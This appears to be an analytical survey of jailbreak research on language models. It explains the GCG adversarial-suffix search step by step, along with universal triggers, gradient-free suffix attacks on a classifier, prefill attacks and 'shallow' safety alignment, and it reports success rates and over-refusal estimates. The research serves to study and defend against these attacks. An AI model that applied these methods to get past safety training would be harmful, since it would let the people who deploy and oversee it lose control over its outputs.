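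*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) measured the reminder's effect on GPT-3.5. The reminder cut the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but it did less against harmful requests that a program had reworded into plainer language. The paper suggests that the reminder helps the model recognise the elaborate, distinctive scenes that hand-written jailbreaks tend to describe, and that plain rewordings offer less to recognise. This explanation is plausible, but the success rates alone can't confirm it.

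Attack success rates also can't show whether the reminder makes a model refuse more harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. The reminder is a good defence only if it raises the chance of refusal much more for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

A rough calculation shows how many extra harmless requests a model could refuse if the reminder affected them as much as attacks. If we treat the drop in attack success from 51.3% to 35.9% as a change in a single probability, and count every failed attack as a refusal, the reminder multiplied the odds of refusal by about 1.9. If it did the same for harmless requests, and the model already refused 2% of them, that share would rise to about 3.7%. Among 100,000 requests, including 1,000 attacks, the reminder would stop 154 attacks and cause about 1,700 extra refusals of harmless requests. The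 true number of extra refusals may be far lower, because a model can respond to the reminder and the request together. Finding it would require counting refusals of harmless requests with and without the reminder.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) adapted the original reminder into several versions, which tell the model, for example, that it "should be", "must be" or "is" responsible, and picked one at random for each input. This is better than testing a single version, because the result may depend on that version's exact wording.

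While studying attacks, Wei and colleagues found that Claude v1.3 refused a harmless control request when it was placed inside role-play scripts written to prevent refusals. The scripts came from a public sharing site and worked well on GPT-4, but never on Claude. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude had apparently learned to react to the script and not only to the request. This finding rests on a single harmless request, which isn't enough to estimate how often such refusals would happen.

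Someone can also cause refusals on purpose. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies attacks that block legitimate users by making a safeguard mistake their requests for harmful ones. One version inserts text into the prompt, and another corrupts the data used to train the safeguard further. An attacker could hide text that accompanies every request in the program on the user's own machine or in its configuration files. The user may never see that text and may notice only that the service keeps refusing their requests, but they can remove the threat by inspecting the program and those files.

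Here a filter around the model can cause the refusal, so the model may never receive the question, though the result is much the same for the user. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this failure or even score it as good safety, so the paper urges developers to test safeguards for wrongly blocked requests.

### What a change of wording can reveal

Kojima and colleagues ran the most informative test of wording, using only harmless prompts. They tried sixteen openings on MultiArith with text-davinci-002, eight of which are enough to show the pattern.

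| Opening of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "First," | 77.3% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | 18.7% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The meaning of the added phrase clearly matters. Extra text alone didn't help, since neither the remark about a restaurant nor "Abrakadabra!" did anything useful. The words "step by step" weren't enough either, because the gain vanished when the sentence went on to ask for an incorrect answer. Phrases with few words in common did almost equally well if both led into reasoning. The table covers one model and one benchmark, but the gaps are so wide that the choice of phrases can hardly explain them.

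A phrase's meaning could still affect the model in two different ways, however. "First," doesn't mention thinking, yet it worked almost as well as the full sentence. The model may have treated it as a cue to solve the problem carefully, or it may simply have continued the text in the usual way, with a first step. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations. They also don't show whether the model, when told to reach an incorrect answer, stopped reasoning or reasoned correctly and then gave a wrong answer as instructed.

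The format of the added text affects accuracy separately from its content. Kojima and colleagues gave the model worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, before questions from AQUA-RAT, a multiple-choice test of algebra. Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, close to the 33.5% achieved with the step-by-step sentence. The same examples raised accuracy on MultiArith, which asks for a number, only from 17.7% to 27.0%, while the step-by-step sentence raised it to 78.7%. The examples involved no algebra or arithmetic, so much of their benefit seems to have come from showing the model what an answer should look like.

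Experiments with hand-written phrases cannot easily separate these influences. When Wei and colleagues replaced an agreeable opening with "Hello!", they changed its meaning, length, individual tokens and likely continuation at once. They could see that the answers changed, but not which of those differences caused the change or where in the network it took effect. Finding that out requires access to the model's internal activations, which the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude did not provide. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied open-weight models and found that GCG suffixes dominate the model's attention far more than hand-written phrases do, so an explanation of one may not apply to the other.

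## Experiments that search for the added text

An experimenter can have a program search for the added text instead of writing it by hand. The program changes the text a token or a word at a time, measures how each change affects the model's output, and keeps the changes that bring the output closer to what the experimenter wants. The result is often gibberish, because the program usually doesn't score the text for readability.

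### Triggers and automatic prompts

This kind of search predates today's chat assistants. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for triggers, short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input from a dataset. One test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to say whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the first sentence does imply the second, triggers cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so the triggers were steering the model away from the correct answer, not just confusing it.

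Wallace and colleagues also used triggers to confirm that models trained on SNLI exploit biases in that dataset. Because a trigger doesn't depend on the input, it can reveal general patterns in a model's behavior. In a question-answering test, a trigger produced the same answer to 72% of "why" questions. Triggers of several words tend to be nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a project based on this work, attributes this to a search that updates each token separately.

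*AutoPrompt* (2020) used a similar search to find out what a model knows. In each round, the program scored new prompts on a separate batch of examples and kept the best token for the next round. The paper reports higher accuracy with these prompts than with the ones researchers had been writing by hand. It tested two small early models, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large, on tasks such as judging sentiment and recalling facts, but did not test refusals.

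### What GCG tries to minimise

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, applied this kind of search to chat models that refuse harmful requests, on which earlier automatic searches had not worked reliably. Their method, GCG, changes only a suffix added after the request.

A search needs a number to minimize. Zou and colleagues chose one that falls as the model becomes more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help and restating the request. Measuring the likelihood of one particular full answer would ignore the many other acceptable answers, and a target written for one request is no use for another. Measuring only the first word would also favor a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, since that suffix would make an agreeable first word more likely too.

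The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening. If x is the request, s the suffix and y₁ … y_H the tokens of the target opening, then

L(s) = −ln P(y₁ … y_H | x, s) = −Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this loss as the "surprise" of the target tokens. For example, a harmless opening might have three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.045 and a loss of about 3.1. If a better suffix raises the first probability to 0.8 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss falls to about 1.0.

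This loss covers only the target opening of the answer. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had started to agree would go on to answer. A search can therefore reach a low loss and still fail, if the model writes the target opening and then refuses.

### How the search picks a token

Testing every possible change would take far too long. The suffixes in the main experiments had 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like LLaMA's, there are 640,000 ways to replace a single token, and testing each one requires running the model.

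GCG narrows the choice with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes. A token can't change slightly, so the method first writes each one as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the token in use and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vector that the model would normally look up for the token, but the multiplication has a gradient, unlike the lookup. A single backward pass then gives a number gᵢ(b) for every position i in the suffix and every token b in the vocabulary.

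If the suffix now has token a at position i, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

ΔL ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a).

This linear estimate takes the slope of the loss at the current suffix and assumes that the slope stays the same up to the new token. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on searching for prompts that activate chosen features inside a model, calls this the method's operative assumption. The assumption is often wrong because changing a whole token is a large jump, so GCG uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist.

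Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for all positions in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from these shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its true loss.
5. Keep the altered suffix with the lowest true loss, and start again from there.

With 20 positions, the shortlists hold 5,120 swaps, and each step tests 512 of them, or a tenth. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so they tested 256,000 suffixes for a single request. The method is greedy because each step takes the best swap it tested, without checking whether a worse one would lead to a lower loss later. In the published version, the best of the 512 new suffixes replaces the current one even when the current one has a lower loss, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

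AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, but it picks one position first and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions.

### One step with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter wants the answer to "Name three rivers in France." to start with "Bonjour", which we'll treat as one token. The suffix is initially three exclamation marks, and the model starts its answer with "Bonjour" 2% of the time, which gives a loss of 3.9. At the second position in the suffix, the gradient entry is 0.5 for the exclamation mark and −1.5 for "Paris". The estimated change in loss from replacing that exclamation mark with "Paris" is therefore −1.5 − 0.5 = −2.0. The table adds two other candidates.

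| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated new loss | True chance of "Bonjour" | True new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second mark becomes "Paris" | −2.0 | 1.9 | 1% | 4.6 |
| Third mark becomes "French" | −1.4 | 2.5 | 15% | 1.9 |
| First mark becomes "hello" | −0.9 | 3.0 | 5% | 3.0 |

The gradient ranks "Paris" first, but running the model shows that "Paris" increases the loss. A small step towards "Paris" may make French words in general more likely, while the whole word leads the model to write about the Seine instead of a greeting. The estimate for "hello" is almost exactly right, and the one for "French" underestimates how much it lowers the loss. GCG keeps "French" and computes a new gradient, because adding "French" to the suffix may have changed the effect of every other swap.

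Using the gradient alone would have halved the chance of "Bonjour". With the check, the search raised that chance from 2% to 15%.

To find one suffix for many requests, GCG gives each request its own target opening and adds up the losses. Zou and colleagues started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two chat models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In the first test, the program searched for a complete prompt that would make the model write an exact harmful string, and repeated this for 100 strings. In the second, it searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful requests. In the third, it searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests, and the researchers then tried that suffix on 100 new requests. In the second and third tests, any reasonable attempt to comply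 counted as a success, and a person sometimes had to judge whether the model had made one.

| Test | AutoPrompt, Vicuna | GCG, Vicuna | AutoPrompt, Llama 2 | GCG, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strings, a search for each | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Requests, a suffix for each | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| The same suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

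Two other search methods never exceeded a success rate of 11% in these tests. All four methods used suffixes of the same length and ran for the same number of steps, so a model's apparent resistance depends heavily on the search method. If researchers had tested Llama 2 with only the two weakest methods, they would have reported almost perfect resistance. As with the control texts of Bhargava and colleagues, a low success rate is only a lower bound on what a better search might achieve.

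The best evidence that GCG beats AutoPrompt comes from the exact-string tests, where each figure rests on 100 separate searches. The gap on new requests, 84% for GCG against 35% for AutoPrompt, is weaker evidence because it compares only one suffix from each method and doesn't show how much the results would vary if the searches were run again. When each request had its own suffix, GCG succeeded on 56 of 100 requests on Llama 2 and AutoPrompt on 45, a difference that could easily be chance.

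On Llama 2, one shared suffix surprisingly worked on 84% of requests not used to find it, while suffixes tailored to individual requests worked on only 56%. Part of the reason may be that the shared search tests each candidate on up to 25 requests, so it does far more computation in the same number of steps. A shared suffix also can't succeed by exploiting a quirk of one request's wording, which may push the search towards text with a more general effect.

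Later measurements on Llama 2 7B Chat found very different success rates. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reported 40%, using a suffix for each request and GPT-4 as the judge. Wan and colleagues, who labeled responses by hand, found that GCG suffixes succeeded only about 4% to 5% of the time on that model and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The suffixes, requests and judges all differed, so these figures don't contradict each other. The 84% figure applies to one suffix, under one standard of success, on a model from 2023, and is not a general success rate for GCG on Llama 2.

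Zou and colleagues also tested their suffixes on commercial models that they had not used in the search. Whether the suffixes transfer to such models requires separate evidence.

### How many requests one suffix works on

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much success rates vary between suffixes, which a single overall rate doesn't show. They collected 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight chat model from 2024. GCG had searched for each suffix using only one request. They then tried every suffix on the same 741 harmful requests, for a total of almost 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.65 counted as a success.

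Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, or about 15 of the 741, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. For each suffix, at most one of those successes could be the request used in the search, so most of the suffixes also worked on other requests. They did so even though the loss measured only how likely the model was to begin its answer to that one request with a particular phrase.

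Ben-Tov and colleagues took the 1,200 suffixes from 300 searches, including their intermediate steps, so the results are not independent. Suffixes from the same search may share many tokens, which probably makes the distribution weaker evidence about rare, very strong suffixes than 1,200 independent suffixes would be. It is still much better evidence than one suffix. The choice of which suffix to report also matters a lot, because reporting the best of the 1,200 would give a very different picture of the same method on the same model than reporting one chosen at random.

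In a smaller experiment with ten searches, repeated three times, the average suffix worked on 11% of requests to Gemma 2, 2% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 35% of requests to Qwen2.5 1.5B. These averages depend on the models as well as the suffixes. If a model already answers some of the 741 requests without a suffix, those requests count as successes for every suffix.

The same experiment compared these single-request suffixes with one that the program had searched for on all ten requests together. On Gemma 2, no single-request suffix did better than the joint one in any repetition. On Qwen2.5, at least one of them did better in all three repetitions, and on Llama 3.1 in two. A suffix can therefore work on many requests even if the program did not search on many, as Zou and colleagues did. Ben-Tov and colleagues connect the differences between suffixes to how strongly each one dominates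 the model's attention.

### Before the request or after it

Researchers using GCG have mostly put the added text at the end of the prompt, by convention. The search works just as well on a prefix, because the loss and the gradient have the same form wherever the text is placed.

Eddoubi and colleagues compared prefixes with suffixes on five open-weight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2024. They took 100 harmful requests, used GCG to search once for a prefix and once for a suffix, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. They then moved each text to the other end of the request and counted a success if either placement worked.

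| Model | Found and tested as a prefix | Found as a prefix, either place | Found and tested as a suffix | Found as a suffix, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

The prefix did better on Qwen2.5 and the suffix did better on Mistral, so neither placement is better on every model. With 100 requests, the Mistral gap is far too large to be chance, and the Qwen2.5 gap is just large enough to be convincing if we treat the two sets of results as independent. The differences on the other three models are too small to show which placement is better. A second run of each search would help show whether placement caused the gaps, because the random draws in GCG can also make one set of texts better than the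 other.

The attention arithmetic doesn't predict which placement works better here. It suggests that the two might differ when one text is used for many requests, but this comparison can't test that because its texts were made for individual requests.

The figures for either placement should be compared with the others carefully, because they are based on two tries per request instead of one. On Vicuna, the text found as a prefix failed on 17 requests, and moving it to the end succeeded on 16 of those. The same move helped with only 1 of 65 failures on Llama 2, 1 of 40 on Qwen2.5, and 9 of 29 on Mistral. If a second try were enough by itself, we'd expect it to help more on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Vicuna may comply when almost any text is added after the request, in which case the particular tokens hardly matter. Putting random text in the same place would test this.

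Eddoubi and colleagues conclude that testing only one position underestimates how often such text can succeed. This is true of these models, but the underestimate is a single request for five of the ten model-and-method pairs and zero for a sixth. In a pilot on 50 requests, reported in *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the end of the prompt was never the best position for the added text.

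### A search without gradients

Searches can also work without access to a model's internals, as long as the model returns a number to improve. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) ran such a search on Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Jev is a typed decision model, so it writes no text. A developer supplies a question with fixed answer options, such as "Is this news text about sports?", and the model returns a probability for each option. The text to classify goes in a separate field, and the experimenters could add a suffix only to that field.

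The first attempts used ordinary commands, such as a request to output "no" or to ignore earlier instructions. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails.

A program then searched for suffixes. It kept the 16 best found so far and made 64 altered copies of them in each round by substituting, inserting, deleting or moving words. It ranked the copies mainly by the probability that Jev gave to "no". The suffixes could have at most 32 tokens and could not use words connected with the subject of the question, so a suffix for the sports question could not mention a team or a league. With this restriction, a text about sports is still about sports after the suffix is added, so a changed answer is an error.

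For each of nine datasets, the program searched for one suffix using ten documents. Liu and colleagues then tried that suffix on up to 30 other documents for which Jev had correctly and confidently answered "yes". The suffixes changed 114 of these 264 answers (43%) to "no", while a neutral note of a few words changed none. The rate ranged from 10% for both news texts and paper abstracts to 67% for patents. Jev had withstood more than 10,000 tests with fixed phrases, but a fairly simple search found suffixes that changed its answers.

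As on Llama 2, shared suffixes did better than suffixes made for individual inputs, which flipped only 58 of 180 documents. The shared search could use up to about 50,000 queries (5,000 candidates tested on ten documents each), while the search for each individual document stopped at 2,000. The share of documents flipped was still rising when the individual searches reached that limit.

Some suffixes also worked on other questions. The best case was a suffix that the program found for full scientific papers, with a question about computer science. It flipped 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, though only half of the new documents in its own. Across all 72 combinations of a suffix with a dataset it was not made for, the average was 18%.

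### Does the found text act as an instruction?

A suffix could change Jev's answers because the model follows it as a command, because the model treats it as a true claim, or because particular words shift the answer regardless of their meaning. Liu and colleagues ran three tests to distinguish these explanations. None of their nine suffixes contains an explicit request for an answer, and most look like a scrambled second question about the answer.

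The first test altered the suffixes. In a new round of queries, the original suffixes flipped 122 of the 264 documents, or 46%. The altered versions flipped 3% when the answer word was replaced with its opposite, and none when it was deleted or the tokens were shuffled. Six suffixes contained the word "question". Without it they flipped 4%, though one of the six kept about half its effect.

Most of these changes would also have stopped an instruction from working. If a suffix amounts to "say no", then changing "no" to "yes" should remove the flips, and so should shuffling the suffix until it means nothing. Removing the word "question" gives better evidence that the exact words matter, because the word asks for nothing and yet most of the suffixes failed without it. The failed commands also suggest this, since they asked for a "no" much more clearly. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments,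 by contrast, the meaning of the phrases mattered more than the exact words. A more direct test would reword each suffix while keeping its meaning, if it has one.

In the second test, the developer's question included a warning to treat the text as untrusted and not to follow any instructions in it. With the warning, the number of flipped documents rose from 122 (46%) to 155 (59%). If the suffixes acted as instructions, the warning should have lowered that number.

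That total combines a rise in flips on five datasets, from 80 to 148 out of 150, with a fall on the other four, from 42 to 7 out of 114.

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to the wording of the warning, which tells the model to ignore commands. The warning contains the word "question", which also occurs in six of the nine suffixes, so it may supply part of the pattern. Results on three of the five datasets are good evidence for this. Without the word "question", the suffixes no longer flipped any document under the plain question, but they flipped 30, 27 and 19 of 30 documents when the warning was present.

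The third test compared Jev's answers in two formats. Every request asked the question both as a statement to judge true or false and as a choice between named options, using the same document and suffix. A suffix that acted as a command to say "no" should affect both answers. On the five datasets where the warning had backfired, the suffixes flipped many of the true-or-false answers but left all 150 choices correct. On two of these datasets, Liu and colleagues also had the program search for suffixes that flipped the choices. Those suffixes flipped 22 of 60 choices but only 2 of 60 true-or-false answers.

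A surface pattern is by far the better explanation for the suffixes on these five datasets. The evidence on the other four is much less clear, and the paper's overall conclusion that the suffixes do not act as instructions is too strong for those four. There, the warning worked, and the suffixes flipped about 34 of the 114 choices between options as well as 42 true-or-false answers. These results would be expected if Jev gave some weight to what the text claimed, but also if the suffixes contained a pattern that affects both formats and that the extra words of the warning disrupt.

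## What happens when the answer's first words are fixed

GCG alters a prompt until the model is likely to open its answer with a chosen phrase, while a prefill puts the phrase at the start of the answer without a search. Prefilling is therefore a fairly direct way to test how much a refusal depends on how the answer starts.

### What a prefill does to the probabilities

With a prefill ŷ₁ … ŷₖ, the first token the model generates comes from P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ) instead of P(· | x). *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) counts positions over the whole conversation, so if an answer starts at position p, the model generates its tokens only from position p + k. In most chat models, later tokens can't change earlier computations, so a prefill doesn't affect what the model computes about the request before position p.

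The probability of any particular answer h is a product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ … hₖ | x) × P(hₖ₊₁ … | x, h₁ … hₖ)

The probability of an answer is the chance that the model starts with its first words, multiplied by the chance that it then continues with the rest. Training can make an answer rare by lowering either chance, but a prefill fixes the first words and so sets the first chance to 1.

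Suppose developers train a model to decline requests for limericks. Before training, it opened with a limerick's first line 90% of the time and finished the poem in 95% of those cases, so it produced a limerick 85.5% of the time. If training cuts the chance of that opening to 0.1% but doesn't change the chance of finishing, limericks become 900 times rarer, and anyone testing the model with ordinary requests will conclude that the training worked. But if a user prefills the first line, the model will still finish the limerick 95% of the time. If training had also cut the chance of finishing to 5%, the same prefill would produce a limerick only 5% of the time.

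### The evidence that refusal is shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training mostly does the equivalent of lowering the first factor. They call this shallow safety alignment. Their main evidence comes from Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, two open-weight models that each have a base version and a chat version trained to refuse. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

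To locate the changes that training had made, they took a harmful answer to each request, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed it to the chat model and the base model one token at a time and compared their predictions at each position t with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₜ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁) ln [ P_chat(v | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁) ]

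The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and Dₜ is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, when the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

The low divergence at later positions can be explained at most partly by those words being easy to predict. Two models will both predict an obvious next word however they were trained, but when Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal, the divergence at later positions rose substantially on the same answers.

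They also ran the experiment in reverse by giving the base models the opening of a refusal. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, with no prefill, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. So on this test, prefilling five words reduced harmful answers almost as much as safety training did. Refusals that models write without a prefill also tend to start with a few stock phrases. Llama 2's chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

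This shows that a model could pass an ordinary safety test by learning only the first few words of a refusal, since it could already continue a refusal from there. It doesn't show that training taught these models nothing else. The divergence measurements are better evidence for that claim.

A third experiment supplied the chat version of Llama 2 with the first tokens of the harmful answers. Harmful output rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens, 51.5% with ten, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the rise came from the first five tokens, as shallow alignment predicts.

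However, the curve levels off at 57%. Even with forty tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the model failed to produce a harmful continuation for about two requests in five. If training had changed only the opening, the chat model should be as harmful as the base model given the same forty tokens, and the base model was already harmful on 68.6% of requests with none of the answer supplied. Some of the chat model's resistance therefore probably comes from changes beyond the opening. There is good evidence that safety training acts *mostly* on the first few tokens in these two models, but not that it acts only there.

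### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues argue that training rarely teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In one common kind of training, the model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In another kind, the model is rewarded or penalised for answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

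Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation for why training on a refusal strongly affects its opening but has little effect on the later words, which are easier to predict. When a model trains on a token to which it already gives probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the derivative of that loss with respect to the token's own score is −(1 − p). If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the derivative has a magnitude of 0.98. If it then gives the tenth word a probability of 0.99, because the earlier words make it predictable, the magnitude is only 0.01.

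Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some position in the training answer, the base model gives every next token a probability above 1 − ε. The squared size of the derivatives of its output probabilities with respect to its scores is then below 2ε at those positions. They prove that it stays small over a limited number of sufficiently small training steps, so the model's predictions after that position remain close to the base model's.

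The problem is that ε is large. When Lyu and colleagues measured Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They correctly note that this is high for open-ended text, and they say it supports a weaker version of their assumption. But with ε = 0.5, the bound on the squared derivatives is 1, which every possible distribution satisfies. The pull on each later token would be about 0.5, roughly half the maximum, and a refusal can run to hundreds of tokens. The effect is probably real, but the theorem doesn't establish that it is large enough to explain shallow alignment.

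*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different reason why training might affect later tokens less. It argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that shape them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only its own term.

The retrained Llama 2 is evidence against this being the main cause. Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary ones to preserve the model's abilities, and still changed its predictions well into the answers. Training can evidently change predictions at late positions when the examples contain something to learn there. The better explanation, which doesn't require a theorem, therefore seems to be that normal training lacks such examples.

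It also implies that different training should put the change elsewhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before committing to a decision. The divergence caused by training was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and then faded. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers still suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100, with an average strength of 3.3 on the paper's scale. A staged training method reached 9.0.

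### Longer prefills and later turns

If refusal depends on the first few tokens of the answer, a long prefill should weaken refusal little more than a short one does. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether a longer prefill weakens it more, less or by the same amount.

In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, using the same requests as Qi and colleagues but with harmful openings of different lengths. The success rate fell as the openings got longer, from 81.5% with ten tokens to 78.8% with twenty and 68.5% with forty. The model may have recognised the harm more easily as more of it appeared, or the judge may have found less harm in what was left to write, but we can't tell which from the success rates.

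Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills, of up to 2,500 tokens. Models that had refused nearly 100% of harmful requests, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, refused fewer than 10% after a prefill of only 25 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025 that still accepted prefills, kept refusing at longer prefills than these models did, but its refusal rate was below 25% at 100 tokens. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests in each of four test sets.

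Zhang and colleagues searched only the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases, so they would have missed a model that refused later, or one that moved on to something harmless without apologising. A 500-token prefill already contains much of the harmful answer. Whoever supplies it needs the model much less than someone who supplies five words, so the results for long prefills are more informative about how models work than about what people could get from them.

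Refusals that turn harmful partway through are the more serious challenge to an account based on depth. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short piece of a harmful answer into a refusal, sometimes after a long stretch of refusing, and let the model continue. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully more than 75% of the time. On a version of Llama 2 with some further safety training, a 25-token piece worked in 76.6% of cases in the middle of a refusal and in 75.3% at the very start. With 50 tokens, the rate was 80.4% in both places.

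The position of the harmful text therefore made almost no difference. The outcome depended on the text immediately before the model took over, which suggests that these models were mainly continuing whatever they had last been writing. If the first few tokens had determined the whole response, a model that had begun to refuse should have been safe.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that a short agreeable prefill cut refusals from 100% to 3% in the chat version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from 2024. He then blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the prefill. In the base model, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking a matched amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The base model has no safety training, and therefore no trained refusal to overcome, so its dependence on the prefill must come from ordinary text prediction.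 Kwon concludes that the same is mostly true of the chat model, though he finds a small additional effect that seems specific to safety training.

Refusals fell less on larger models, from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-3. Nearly all of Kwon's work on the mechanism used the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so it's weak evidence about current large models.

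Yang and colleagues studied newer small models, including Qwen3.5 4B (with reasoning switched off) and Gemma 4 E4B. They tracked two internal signals, a refusal signal associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harm signal associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both weakened as the prefill went on, but the refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal stayed above that level. Refusal in these models seems to weaken gradually over the length of a prefill, rather than only in the first few tokens.

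### Fifty open-weight models

In by far the broadest test of prefills, published in February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models from six providers. Their main set had 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every request, they wrote five versions of each kind of prefill, or 115 tries per request.

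Two automated judges scored each answer without seeing the prefill. One rated how much the answer would help someone do harm, and the other marked it as harmful or not. An answer counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 80% of the top score and the second marked it as harmful. For comparison, the experimenters sent each request 115 times with no prefill.

The table gives the share of requests on which at least one try succeeded. "Best kind" is the single kind of prefill that did best on that model, with five tries.

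| Model | No prefill, 115 tries | Best kind, 5 tries | Any kind, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

On five of these six large models, a single kind of prefill worked for most requests, and trying all 23 kinds raised success to nearly 100%. On Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct, asking 115 times without a prefill rarely worked, so extra tries can't explain the result. This is strong evidence that prefills still worked on large open-weight models in early 2026, more than a year after Qi and colleagues described the problem.

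Qwen3-Next Thinking is the exception. No single kind of prefill worked on even a third of the requests, but at least one kind worked on three quarters of them. Different prefills seem to work on different requests, which would be unexpected if the model's only protection were the way it habitually begins its answers.

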